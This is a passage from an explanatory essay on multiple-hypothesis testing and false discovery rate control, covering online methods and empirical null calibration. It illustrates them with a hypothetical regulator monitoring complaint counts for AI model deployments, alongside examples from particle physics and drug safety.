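Efron reports 51 genes under the 20% rule, but the model estimates that about 7% of the genes, or 422, really differ between patients and healthy men. Most of the 422 have results so close to zero that nobody could report them without including many null genes. Efron expects that repeating the whole study would produce another list of about 50 genes that barely overlapped with this one.

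The argument that a result shouldn't change its meaning because of its neighbours is partly right under the two-group model, because the factor e^(4z − 8) depends only on the cell's own result. The initial odds come from the neighbours, but an analyst who knows something specific about a cell can use different odds. Suppose an inspector receives a tip-off that makes a problem with the insurer's assistant as likely as not. If the assistant then has 242 complaints, the probability that the problem is real is 98%, compared with 5% if the cell had only come up in the monthly scan. Frane quotes a 2014 remark by Rothman that corrections suit experiments on psychic phenomena better than studies of drugs, which can be expected to have real effects. Frane objects that a correction counts tests and doesn't express scepticism. That is true of Bonferroni, but the two-group model counts tests and also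 expresses scepticism.

Once each alarm has a probability, it is easy to account for the consequences of errors, as Greenland and Hofman insist on doing. If a wasted check is a quarter as bad for the regulator as a missed problem, as in the last section, an alarm needs only a 20% chance of being real. With one cell in 1,000 affected, the threshold for the insurer's assistant would be 247 complaints, and the whole table would produce about 110 alarms a month. If a wasted check is four times as bad as a missed problem, perhaps because a public investigation would damage an innocent company, an alarm needs an 80% chance of being real. The threshold then rises to 257 complaints, and the table produces about 50 alarms a month.

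## Which tests belong together

The Bonferroni correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and the two-group model all assume that the family of tests has already been chosen, and no theorem determines which tests belong in it. The table shows how much this choice changes the number of monthly complaints about the insurer's assistant needed to trigger an alarm, if the regulator used Bonferroni with a 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm.

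| Family | Tests | Complaints needed |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's complaint count | 1 | 223 |
| All measures for the assistant | 50 | 243 |
| Complaint counts of all deployments | 2,000 | 257 |
| The whole table for one month | 100,000 | 269 |
| The whole table for one year | 1,200,000 | 275 |

*Many phenotypes without many false discoveries*, a paper on genetic studies that test many DNA variants against many traits, gives the usual definition of a family as a group of tests that address one specific scientific question. The regulator's table has the same layout, but the definition does little to settle which tests belong together there, because the assistant's complaint count helps to answer both whether anything is wrong with this assistant, which takes 50 tests, and where complaints are rising, which takes 2,000.

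*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) argues that the reported conclusion should define the family. If the regulator reports that something is wrong with the assistant because at least one of its 50 measures is high, it has had 50 chances to be wrong and should correct for all of them. If it reports only that complaints are up, the conclusion rests on a single test and needs no correction. The statistician Jelle Goeman had argued for correcting across all the tests, because this covers any conclusion the analyst might draw, whether about all of them, some of them or just one. The 2026 paper considers this protection irrelevant to conclusions that nobody reports. That position is consistent, but it doesn't help with a scan, because the regulator's program could send out 5,000 separate reports, each about one cell, and none would need a correction,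 although all of them would be false in an ordinary month.

### Searches that nobody counts

Lyons describes an archaeologist who noticed that a line through two of the large stones at Stonehenge pointed at a particular ancient monument in France, and calculated that randomly placed stones would very rarely do this. But the chance that at least one pair of stones points at some ancient monument in the world is above 50%. A graduate student and CERN's Director-General would also disagree about what counts as "elsewhere", so Lyons asks anyone who quotes a global p-value to say which "elsewhere" it covers.

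According to Dorigo, a physicist who finds a bump in a mass histogram might have to count the range of masses and widths searched, as ATLAS did for its 750 GeV bump, along with any other ways of selecting collisions tried before settling on the published one and any other combinations of particles examined. Colleagues in the same experiment run similar searches on other data, and whether those count depends on who is asking.

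A trial factor calculated from the mass range does not account for some analysis choices. In 1996, the CDF experiment had a bump of almost four sigma at 110 GeV, but it was significant only when physicists used a wide radius to group particles into jets. Another CDF bump from the same year turned out to depend partly on tuned selections.

The regulator's staff could make the same mistake. Suppose they split each cell five ways, for example by language or time of day, and report only the most striking split. They have run up to 500,000 tests, and if they still use the Bonferroni threshold for 100,000, the chance of a false alarm in an ordinary month can be as high as 22% instead of 5%.

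### Padding a family with easy discoveries

Adding tests to a family makes Bonferroni stricter, but it can make the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure more lenient. Suppose nothing new is wrong this month, but 90 of the 100,000 cells record problems that the staff already know about and that are certain to set off alarms. At q = 10%, the procedure will typically add about ten flukes to the list, as it would in any month with 90 real problems. All the alarms the staff didn't expect will therefore be false. The known problems would lower the number of complaints needed to trigger an alarm for the insurer's assistant from 267 to 252.

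False discovery rate control allows more false alarms as the total number of alarms grows, so someone who wants a doubtful result to pass could add tests that are certain to raise an alarm. The simplest defence is to leave out any test whose answer is already known. Another is to weight the alarms by importance, an idea that goes back to Benjamini and Hochberg. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) builds such weights into procedures for tests that arrive one at a time. The analyst has to fix each weight before seeing the result. If 90 known problems each have a weight of 0.01, together they count as less than one alarm and allow almost no extra false alarms.

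*The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) extends the guarantee to several lists at once, so an analyst can choose among them after seeing the data. If the regulator deleted the known problems from its list, the list of ten remaining flukes would be one of the guaranteed lists at most one time in ten.

### Reporting only the interesting families

Dividing the table into smaller families keeps known problems in one family from loosening the threshold in another. But it causes trouble if the regulator reports only some of the families. Suppose it treats each of the 50 measures as a family of 2,000 cells and runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on each at q = 10%. In a month with no real anomalies, each measure has a 10% chance of raising an alarm, so about five will. The monthly report will probably cover only those five, and every anomaly in it will be false. A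 single analysis of the whole table would flag nothing in nine such months out of ten.

Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, calculate the size of this effect when every null hypothesis is true. They select every family whose smallest p-value is below 5%, then apply the Bonferroni correction within each selected family, also at 5%.

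| Families | Tests in each | Families selected | Selected families with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 99% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 20 | 64% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 40% | 12.2% |
| 100 | 2 | 10% | 50.6% |

In every row, about 5% of all families contain a false alarm. The selection always keeps these families, so they make up a larger share of the kept families when it keeps fewer in total.

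Benjamini and Bogomolov's remedy is to multiply the level by the share of families selected. If the regulator selects five of the 50 measures, it should test the cells inside each at 1% instead of 10%. The proof uses the same cancellation as the Benjamini–Hochberg proof. If the analyst selects R of m families, each selected family adds at most 1/R × Rq/m, or q/m, to the average error, so the m families together add at most q. This proof assumes independent families, but Benjamini and Bogomolov also prove the result for positively dependent tests with Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg inside each family.

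The remedy controls the average false share of the selected families, which can be very different from the false share of all their alarms together. Benjamini and Bogomolov give two examples with 40 selected families:

| Alarms in the 40 families | Average false share per family | False share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 36 families with 1 correct alarm; 4 families with 5 correct and 5 false | 5% | 26% |
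| 20 families with 1 correct and 1 false alarm; 20 families with 18 correct | 25% | 5% |

The second row is another case of padding, because the 360 correct alarms in half the families make it hard to see that half the alarms in the other families are false.

Benjamini and Bogomolov suggest defining families of tests by what the researchers want to report. They discuss a study of 740 elderly people that tested 448,293 DNA variants against brain volume at 31,622 locations, about 14 billion tests. Its researchers treated each brain location as a family, but their findings were five variants. Benjamini and Bogomolov would have made each variant a family. By the same logic, a regulator that investigates companies would treat each deployment's cells as a family.

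### When to pool

In *Simultaneous inference*, Efron (2008) examines whether a pooled analysis is accurate for each part of the data. His main example compares brain scans of six dyslexic children with those of six other children at 15,443 locations. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at q = 10% picks out 198 locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses of the two halves pick out 281 locations in the front and none in the back. The pooled threshold of 3.02 sigma is too strict for the front, where 2.69 is enough, and too lenient for the back.

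Dividing the data further changed the answer again. Many of the discoveries were in one band of the front half, where nearly all the results were shifted upwards, possibly because of the scanner. When Efron compared the 1,956 locations in this band with the band's own typical results, none stood out.

He connects the pooled and separate answers with a formula. For a result of a given size in group A,

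chance of a fluke in A = pooled chance of a fluke × (A's share of the null results of that size) / (A's share of all results of that size)

In the two-group model of the regulator's table, a four-sigma result has a 25% chance of being a fluke. Suppose insurance deployments make up 10% of the null results at four sigma but 40% of all results at four sigma. The chance of a fluke is then 25% × 0.1/0.4, or about 6%, for insurance deployments and 25% × 0.9/0.6, or about 38%, for all others. This calculation is most useful for groups too small to analyse alone. In a study of 10,100 genes, a pooled analysis found only one significant gene. Efron then looked at 40 genes already known to respond to the gene p53, and six of them had less than a 10% chance of being flukes.

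Splitting a Bonferroni family in two and giving each half the full 5% doubles the allowance for error. Efron argues that the false discovery rate largely avoids this problem because it is a rate. If each of two lists is 10% false, the combined list is also 10% false. He adds that the argument fails when the expected number of alarms is very small, as it is for the regulator in an ordinary month. With 50 separate analyses at 10%, the month's combined list has a 99.5% chance of containing only flukes.

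Efron's main reason for pooling is sample size. To estimate the share of results beyond a threshold that are false alarms to within about 30%, an analyst needs about ten results beyond it, so a threshold that 1% of cases pass requires about 1,000 cases. But a pooled estimate can be precise and still describe neither of the groups it combines. The regulator therefore has a good case for separating groups of deployments that differ a lot in how often problems occur, provided each group usually produces several alarms.

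### Tests that keep arriving

The regulator scans its table again every month, so its family of tests keeps growing. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once. If the regulator reran it each month on all the data collected so far, an alarm raised in March could disappear in June. If it instead applied the procedure separately to each month's data at q = 10%, about one in ten months with no real anomaly would produce at least one false alarm.

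Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, treat the permitted error as a budget. With a 10% target, the budget starts at 0.1. The regulator sets each test's threshold when the test arrives, using only earlier results. A test at threshold α that raises no alarm reduces the budget by α/(1 − α), so one at 0.02 reduces it by slightly more than 0.02. An alarm adds 0.1. The regulator may not choose a threshold that could take the budget below zero.

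Alarms can refill the budget because the expected number of false alarms never exceeds the sum of the thresholds used. Each new alarm adds one to the list, so the sum can grow by 0.1 while the false share stays within 10%. Strictly, Foster and Stine's rule controls the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms, which is a weaker guarantee than controlling the false discovery rate. Later rules, such as LORD, control the false discovery rate itself when the tests are independent.

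A shared budget could also account for colleagues' searches. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) applies the idea to public databases, where many research teams test hypotheses on the same data and nobody knows how many more tests will follow. If the US health survey had worked this way, the 28 papers on depression would have drawn on one budget. The scheme only works if the database's managers see every test, including unpublished ones.

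*SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) reduces how much real effects add to the estimated number of false alarms. LORD adds every test's full threshold to that estimate, even though only a true null hypothesis can produce a false alarm. SAFFRON adds nothing for a test with a p-value of 0.5 or less and twice the threshold for one above 0.5. A true null has a p-value above 0.5 half the time, so it still adds its full threshold on average, whereas a real effect rarely adds anything. Storey estimates the share of true nulls in the same way.

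Suppose the target is 10% and the regulator starts with a pot of 0.05. The first alarm adds another pot of 0.05, and each later alarm adds a pot of 0.10. Each pot contributes half of its original amount, then a quarter, then an eighth, moving to the next step only after a p-value above 0.5. (SAFFRON allows other sequences, but halving keeps the arithmetic simple.) The threshold for each test is half the sum of the pots' current contributions.

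| Test | p-value | On offer | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | No alarm, no charge |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | Alarm, new pot of 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.025 + 0.025 | 0.025 | No alarm, charge of 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.0125 + 0.0125 | 0.0125 | Alarm, new pot of 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0125 + 0.0125 + 0.05 | 0.0375 | Alarm, new pot of 0.10 |

The charge for test 3 equals the amount available, so the charges can never add up to more than the pots, which total 0.30, or 10% of the number of alarms. SAFFRON's running estimate of the false share is the total charge divided by the number of alarms, here 0.05/3, or 1.7%.

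Test 5 raised an alarm with a p-value of 0.030, which would have been too high to raise one at test 1, so the order of the tests matters. An analyst who can put the most likely problems first may find more of them than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would. In simulations of 1,000 tests, SAFFRON detected considerably more real effects than LORD when they were common, but about the same number when they were rare. At least one audit of AI models for unknown behaviours has used SAFFRON, but it would gain little over LORD on a table where one cell in 1,000 has a problem.

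### When the budget runs dry

A long period without alarms uses up the budget. With a 10% target and the default settings that the 2017 paper by Ramdas and colleagues gives for its improved version of LORD, the threshold for the first cell is 0.0025, or 239 complaints for the insurer's assistant. If there are no alarms, the number of complaints needed rises to 278 by the last cell of the first month and to 284 after a year, when the threshold is one in a billion. The assistant's threshold would therefore depend heavily on its place in the file, even within a single month.

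Ramdas and colleagues call exhausting the budget "alpha-death". They also describe the opposite problem, "piggybacking". A run of real anomalies builds up a large budget, and if the anomalies then stop, the lenient thresholds let through a string of false alarms. The false discovery rate over all tests so far stays under control, but the rate over recent tests jumps.

Ramdas and colleagues let old alarms count for less. Each alarm, true or false, loses a fixed fraction of its weight with every new test, and the procedure controls the expected false share of the weighted alarms. For an alarm from a year ago to count half as much as a new one, alarms would have to lose about 6% of their weight each month. This limits piggybacking, but a procedure whose budget is nearly empty also has to stop testing until the old alarms have faded, and then start again with a full budget. A regulator can hardly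 stop watching for months. Ramdas and colleagues also suggest restarting on a fixed date, such as the start of each year. With a starting budget of 0.05, this would cause at most one false alarm in 20 quiet years on average, but the thresholds would still become very strict towards the end of each year.

*Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) calls alpha-death the biggest practical problem in its field. It modifies LORD and SAFFRON so that they keep working through quiet periods, but this loosens the guarantee. The modified methods add a constant to the number of alarms before calculating the share that are false. If the constant is 1, a lone false alarm counts as 50% false instead of 100%.

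Dependence between tests is another weakness, since the insurer's assistant in May is much like the one in April. *e-GAI* (2025) replaces p-values with e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so large values count against it. Its versions of LORD and SAFFRON control the false discovery rate under weaker assumptions about how the tests are related.

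### Limited data and automated researchers

Data can also be the scarce resource. An analyst who estimates a p-value from N simulated ordinary months can't get a value below 1/(N + 1). To reach the Bonferroni threshold for the whole table, the regulator would need about two million simulated months for each cell. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (Perets and Mannor, 2026) cites guidelines that call for about 10,000 reference samples per test, even with only 1,000 tests and a 5% target. Its method needs fewer because it accounts for the uncertainty in each p-value and shares information between related tests. It also includes a policy for choosing which tests get more samples. Unlike alpha-investing, it applies to a fixed set of tests that the analyst judges together.

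AI systems that generate and test their own hypotheses make endless families of tests a practical problem. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight at the 5% level. In a simulation of that size with some real effects, the false discovery rate was 41%. Sargsyan's program uses LORD and prevents the AI system from running a test without updating the budget. It reduced the rate to about 1%, below the 5% target, so the rule was stricter than necessary.

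The program also deals with one of Dorigo's hidden choices by letting the AI system try any number of selections on exploration data, then running the final test on data that the system's code should never have seen. This separation is less secure than the budget. Sargsyan built a sandbox that keeps the test data out of the system's reach, but the main program does not use it yet, and no sandbox can hide a public dataset that comes with a standard software library. The design also uses a lot of data, because every hypothesis needs its own untouched portion for the final test.

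## Whether the model of chance can be trusted

Every rule described so far, from Bonferroni to alpha-investing, assumes that the p-values are correct. In a wide scan they have to be correct far out in the tails of the null distribution, where analysts have little data to check them and a small error in the distribution matters most.

The insurer's assistant shows how easily such an error arises. The standard deviation of 14 complaints assumes that the true complaint rate is exactly 2% every month. Suppose the rate drifts with the weather and the renewal season, with a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points. Drift and chance together give a standard deviation of 16.8 complaints, 1.2 times the assumed value. If all 100,000 cells vary 1.2 times as widely as assumed, an apparent five-sigma result is really 4.2 sigma.

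| Threshold | False alarms in an ordinary month, spread as assumed | Spread 1.2 times as wide | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 8,500 | 1.7 times |
| Three sigma | 135 | 620 | 4.6 times |
| 3.83 sigma | 6 | 70 | 11 times |
| Bonferroni (4.9 sigma) | 0.05 | 2.3 | 46 times |
| Five sigma | 0.03 | 1.5 | 54 times |

If the cells are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month under Bonferroni is about 90% instead of 5%.

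Consider a month with 100 real problems of four standard errors each. With the right curve, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at q = 10% sets a threshold of 3.83 sigma, catches 57 of the problems and raises six false alarms. With the wrong curve, it would do even worse than the table suggests, because the extra flukes would also lower the threshold to about 3.5 sigma. It would raise some 255 alarms, of which about 190, or nearly 75%, would be false.

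### Large significances that came from mistakes

Lyons reports that statisticians think it crazy to believe probability distributions so far into their tails, especially where systematic errors are involved. According to Dorigo, Matts Roos and colleagues (1975) studied 306 measurements of the masses and lifetimes of kaons and hyperons, two groups of short-lived particles. For each measurement they calculated the residual, which is its distance from the average value divided by the error the experimenters had stated. The residuals fitted a Student curve with ten degrees of freedom, stretched by a factor of 1.11, rather than the normal curve that correctly stated errors would give. The two curves look much alike in the middle, but the Student curve has heavier tails. On one side, it puts 1 result in 90 beyond three sigma, compared with 1 in 740 for the normal curve.

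At five sigma the same curve would give 1 result in 1,800 instead of 1 in 3.5 million, and the regulator's table would produce about 57 five-sigma flukes a month. Dorigo rightly warns against extrapolating that far. Even if the curve were exactly correct, we would expect fewer than one of the 306 residuals to lie beyond five sigma, so the data cannot be used to test it there or to confirm the normal curve.

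Some of the largest false signals in physics each had a single cause that no error estimate included, such as the loose cable behind the faster-than-light neutrinos. The OPERA experiment timed neutrinos travelling from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. A neighbouring experiment, ICARUS, checked the result, and CERN ran special beams to help check it. Dorigo notes that OPERA had no control sample. In a search for a new particle, physicists can usually test their background estimate on collisions where the particle should not appear, but OPERA had no comparable way to test its clocks.

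The LHCb experiment made a different kind of mistake with R(K), which compares how often a B meson decays into a kaon and two muons with how often it decays into a kaon and two electrons. The Standard Model predicts that the two rates are almost equal. LHCb's early measurements disagreed with this, and physicists counted them among several hints of new physics in B meson decays. In December 2022 LHCb published a result much closer to the prediction. Lyons writes that LHCb appears to have overlooked a source of background in the original measurement.

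Repeating the experiment, as Rosenfeld advised, doesn't expose such mistakes if the equipment stays the same, because more data makes a mistake more significant, just as it does a real effect. CDF's 2011 bump in pairs of jets with a W boson, one of the false claims on Dorigo's list, grew as data came in, and physicists later blamed it on two kinds of background contamination.

Physicists can also bias a result while correcting it. Lyons recalls a 1979 experiment that measured the electric charge of small levitated spheres and reported some charges in multiples of one third, which would have meant that free quarks exist. Luis Alvarez noticed that the raw results needed large corrections and suggested that the team do the next analysis blind, without seeing the answer until the corrections were final. The team published no further papers on the subject.

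### The W boson and the muon

In 2022 CDF announced the most precise measurement yet of the W boson's mass, based on four million W decays from a collider that had shut down more than a decade before. The result, 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, was seven sigma above the Standard Model's prediction. CERN Courier's *W mass snaps back* describes how this led the ATLAS team to reanalyse its older data, which still agreed with the prediction. CMS then published its first measurement, which was nearly as precise as CDF's and also agreed with the prediction.

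*Mass and Width of the W Boson* (Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar, 2026) reports that a working group with experts from the experiments tried to combine all the W mass measurements and found only a 0.06% probability that they are compatible. Without CDF's measurement, the probability is 96.9%. As of May 2026, the official world average therefore excludes CDF's measurement. It is 80,362.5 ± 7.7 MeV, against a prediction of 80,357 ± 6 MeV.

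Grünewald and colleagues name no cause for the disagreement, so CDF's mistake, if it made one, is still unidentified. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because CDF's value is nearly six sigma from the average of the others. A slightly underestimated error would not explain the disagreement either, since CDF's stated error would have to be about four times larger to reduce the gap with theory to two sigma. But the whole discrepancy is less than 0.1% of the mass, so one small flaw in the calibration or the modelling could account for it. When CDF reprocessed an earlier part of its data with a better understanding of the proton and of particle tracks, its measured mass rose by 13.5 MeV, which is more than the total error it now quotes.

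For the muon, the weak point was the theoretical prediction. *Muon g-2*, a conference abstract, reports that an experiment at Brookhaven in the early 2000s found a gap of about three sigma between the measured strength of the muon's magnetism and the theoretical value. By 2023 the gap was about four sigma, and Lyons warned that it would be hard to tell whether the theory was wrong, the experiment was wrong or new particles existed.

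The Fermilab experiment confirmed Brookhaven's measurement, but the gap between measurement and prediction closed because theorists changed the prediction. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, their joint 2025 update, describes the most important change as a new estimate of the hadronic vacuum polarization, the contribution from short-lived particles made of quarks. Theorists had calculated this contribution from electron–positron collision data, but a new measurement of those collisions conflicted with earlier ones.

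*The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon* (Hertzog and Hoferichter, 2025) gives a measured value of 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 and a prediction of 116,592,033 ± 62, both in units of 10⁻¹¹. The difference is now only 0.6 sigma, but this is weaker support for the Standard Model than it sounds, because the error on the prediction is about four times the error on the measurement. If theorists reduced their error to match the experiment's and neither value changed, the difference would be 1.9 sigma.

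### Fitting the null to the data

An analyst who runs one test has to assume that the theoretical distribution of chance results is correct. In *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* (2004), Efron proposes that an analyst who runs hundreds of tests can instead estimate this distribution from the results, because nearly all of them come from cases with no real effect. He calls the estimated distribution the empirical null.

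His main example is a study of 1,391 HIV patients, which tested whether each of six drugs caused mutations at each of 74 sites on the virus's genome. Under the theoretical curve, the central peak of the 444 results, measured in sigma, should have had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The actual peak had mean −0.35 and standard deviation 1.20. For results about three sigma out on the side that indicates mutations, the estimated chance of a fluke is 10% with the theoretical curve and 61% with an empirical curve fitted to the actual peak. Switching to the empirical curve reduces the number of drug–site pairs with an estimated chance of a fluke below 10% from 53 to 35.

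Efron's method has three steps:

1. Draw a histogram of all the results and fit a smooth curve f(z) to it.
2. Take the logarithm of the curve near its peak. If the null results follow a normal curve with mean δ and standard deviation σ, the logarithm is a parabola: log f(z) ≈ −½ × ((z − δ)/σ)² + constant.
3. Read δ from the position of the parabola's top, and σ from how sharply it bends there.

The number of real effects changes only the constant, not the position or the bend, so the analyst doesn't have to know that number. The estimate should use only the centre because real effects stretch the tails. Half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles, a common robust measure, gives a standard deviation of 1.47 for the HIV data instead of 1.20.

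Shuffling the data, a common way to estimate chance variation, would not have found the problem. Efron randomly reassigned the patients' drug records 20 times and got a spread of 0.965, slightly narrower than that of the theoretical curve. Doctors had not prescribed the drugs at random, and patients differed in age, earlier treatment and years since infection. Differences like these can widen the spread of the real results, but shuffling removes their effect.

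The method assumes that at least 90% of the tests are null. Efron shows that when this holds, the real effects can widen the central peak to at most 1.04 and shift it by at most 0.07, wherever they lie. Nearly 30% of the drug–site pairs would need to have real effects to produce the peak in the HIV data, and the histogram alone can't rule that out. In a more detailed model that Efron fitted to the histogram, 61% of the pairs have no effect, 29% a small one and 11% a large one. He counts the small effects as "uninteresting" and includes them in the null, because a screening exercise that flagged 39% of its cases would be little use. His method therefore tests whether a case stands out from the others, not whether it has any effect.

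For a regulator that can check only 50 alarms a month, this is mostly the right question, but it misses cases where many deployments get worse together. Suppose every assistant is the size of the insurer's and receives one standard error more complaints than usual, or 28,000 extra complaints a month in total. The peak and the empirical null both move up by one, so the number of alarms stays the same. The regulator should therefore track the centre and width of each measure's peak as results in their own right. A shift of this size would be unmistakable in the average of 2,000 cells.

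An empirical null can also eliminate every finding. In a comparison of 3,226 genes in breast cancer patients with two different mutations, the theoretical curve gave 35 genes with less than a 10% chance of being flukes, while the empirical null, with a standard deviation of 1.58, gave none. Efron found that the measurements from the eight patients in one group were correlated in two blocks of four, a likely reason for the difference, since the study then had less independent information than its 15 patients suggested. He concludes only that it is dangerous to compare the results with the theoretical curve, not that the genes behave identically in the two groups.

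A null distribution with a single width suits the regulator's deployments poorly because they differ greatly in size. A drift of 0.09 percentage points widens the insurer's results by a factor of 1.2, but the same drift is about 6.6 sigma for an assistant with a million conversations a month because chance variation is so small at that volume.

### Pairs known to have no effect

Drug-safety researchers have the same difficulty, since some drugs have a thousand times as many users as others. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, measured bias directly with negative controls, which are pairs of a drug and an illness it is believed not to cause. They first reproduced two published studies as closely as they could in databases covering millions of American patients. One had linked isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, to liver injury, and the other had linked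 antidepressants such as sertraline to bleeding in the upper digestive tract.

They then ran the same analyses on drugs that no product label, standard reference book or published study connected with the illness. Enough data existed to test 34 such drugs for liver injury and 46 for bleeding. About 5% of these controls should have been significant at the 5% level.

| Design | What it compares | Controls | Significant | Significant after calibration | Average odds or rate ratio (1 = no bias) |
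|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort (liver injury) | Patients on the drug and similar patients not on it | 34 | 17 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Case–control (bleeding) | Past drug use of patients with and without the illness | 46 | 33 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Self-controlled (bleeding) | The same patients' time on and off the drug | 46 | 33 | 3 | 2.2 |

In the two designs that studied bleeding, a typical harmless drug appeared to more than double the risk. The cohort design's estimates were right on average, but half of its harmless drugs still showed statistically significant effects, because the estimates for individual drugs were biased, some upward and some downward.

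Schuemie and colleagues assume that each drug has its own bias, drawn from a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and estimate both from the controls. If y is the logarithm of a new drug's estimated risk ratio and s is its standard error, the calibrated result in sigma is

(y − μ) / √(τ² + s²)

The ordinary test uses the same formula with μ and τ set to zero. Isoniazid appeared to multiply the odds of liver injury by 4, which is about 6.8 sigma by the ordinary test. Calibration reduces this to 2.5 sigma, a two-sided p-value of 0.01. Sertraline appeared to multiply the odds of bleeding by 2.2, which is about 11 sigma by the ordinary test, but the calibrated p-value is 0.71 because harmless drugs showed similar apparent increases.

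To check the method, Schuemie and colleagues calibrated each control using only the others. Five of the 46 case–control results stayed significant, about twice the intended share, but five or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time. They also applied plausible amounts of bias to estimates from 4,970 published abstracts. Under the mildest assumption, in which bias averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the logarithmic scale, at least 54% of the significant findings lost their significance. This figure is rough because it assumes that the same distribution of bias applies to thousands of unrelated studies. But the assumed standard deviation was lower than those in their own three designs, which ranged from 0.28 to 0.54.

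More data reduce s but leave τ unchanged. If the insurer's complaint rate drifts by 0.09 points from month to month, a rise from 2% to 2.3% cannot exceed about 3.2 sigma in a single month, even with ten million conversations. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* applies the same formula to drug monitoring, where researchers test repeatedly as data accumulate, much as the regulator does in its monthly scan.

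### The dispute over calibration

Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, call routine use of empirical calibration premature. The method works only if the bias of the drug under study comes from the same normal distribution as the biases of the controls, and nobody knows how often real data satisfy this. In their simulations, mild departures from this assumption made the method too strict, while extreme ones produced too many false positives. Calibration also made it considerably harder to detect real harm. They would rather report random and systematic error separately.

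Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2016), in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, reply that the simulations are unrealistic. In one, the average control seemed to triple the risk while the drug of interest had almost no bias, as might happen with a newly marketed drug. A sensible researcher who saw such controls would abandon the analysis. Real controls vary much more. In a comparison of two painkillers, their controls included ingrowing nails, allergic rhinitis and obsessive compulsive disorder, and calibration still worked on each. They argue that the bias of the drug under study probably falls within so wide a spread, and that any error would tend to make the p-value too large.

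They accept that calibration misses more real effects, but attribute this to bias in the underlying analysis. In the crude comparison of painkillers, no risk ratio between 0.6 and 2.1 could become significant after calibration, however large the sample. When they matched patients on medical history, little bias remained and calibration changed almost nothing. If missed effects matter most, they suggest raising the threshold on the calibrated p-value, because the false alarm rate can still be measured.

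The reply is convincing about the simulations but does not answer the main objection. Testing each control against the others shows that the controls resemble one another, but Schuemie and colleagues concede that they have no evidence beyond the set. The choice of controls therefore matters a great deal. Schuemie and colleagues point out that a variable with no possible bias, such as the last digit of someone's postcode, would be useless as a control. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* also finds that unsuitable controls weaken the method, which works best against unmeasured confounders.

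The regulator could use as controls deployments whose model, instructions and customers did not change during the month. Their complaint counts still vary with the weather, the renewal season and changes in record-keeping, which are the biases it needs to measure. The danger is a change that the company did not report, or did not know about because its AI supplier made it. Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, warns that invalid controls distort the fitted null and the p-values that depend on it. A few bad updates among the supposedly unchanged deployments would widen the null and make similar updates elsewhere look normal.

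Neither remedy provides much information about the far tail. Efron fits a curve to the centre of the histogram and assumes that it also describes the tails, and 46 controls can test a 5% threshold but not a threshold of one in 100,000. The regulator has far more data. If half its deployments went unchanged each month, a year would yield 600,000 control results, of which about 19 should exceed four sigma after calibration. A count of 100 would reveal a tail like the one Roos and colleagues found. Fewer than one result should exceed five sigma, so even a year of controls couldn't confirm a five-sigma p-value.

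### One update, thousands of cells

A shock that moves many cells together can make the monthly results misleading even if every p-value is correct. Suppose each cell's result has two parts, one shared by all cells in that month and one of its own, and the shared part accounts for a tenth of the variance. Each cell still follows the assumed curve over the long run, and a three-sigma threshold still produces an average of 135 false alarms a month. If the cells were independent, the count would be between 112 and 158 in about 95% of ordinary months, but the shared part makes it vary much more.

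| Shared part this month | How often | False alarms at three sigma |
|---|---|---|
| At least two standard deviations low | 1 month in 44 | 6 or fewer |
| At least one standard deviation low | 1 month in 6 | 24 or fewer |
| Exactly average | | 78 |
| At least one standard deviation high | 1 month in 6 | 233 or more |
| At least two standard deviations high | 1 month in 44 | 629 or more |

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee survives this kind of positive dependence, but only as an average over good and bad months.

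An empirical null removes the swings if the regulator refits it every month. When the shared part is two standard deviations high, it raises every cell, and therefore the centre of the histogram, by about 0.6 sigma. Measuring from the new centre and using that month's slightly narrower spread returns the expected number of false alarms to 135. A null fitted once to several years of data would not help, because the shared part averages out over that time and the curve looks correct.

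A software update usually affects only part of the table. Suppose an AI supplier changes the model behind 200 deployments, and the results in their 10,000 cells rise by one standard error. Those cells then produce about 228 three-sigma alarms instead of 14. Because the cells make up only a tenth of the table, the central peak hardly moves, and an empirical null fitted to the whole table keeps nearly all the extra alarms. A separate null fitted to the 200 deployments would remove them, but it would also remove the evidence that the update had an effect.

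The better response depends on the cause. If a public holiday raised the counts, the regulator should subtract its effect. If the update did, the 228 alarms all reflect one real event, and staff could spend more than four months rediscovering it if they took the alarms one at a time. Deployments in the same country that use other suppliers' models help to identify the cause, because only the holiday would affect them. The regulator can also test the average complaint result of the 200 deployments as a single cell. If every deployment rises by one standard error, the change is too small to notice in the insurer's assistant alone but is about 14 sigma in the average, provided the deployments are otherwise independent.

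## What each rule costs in missed effects

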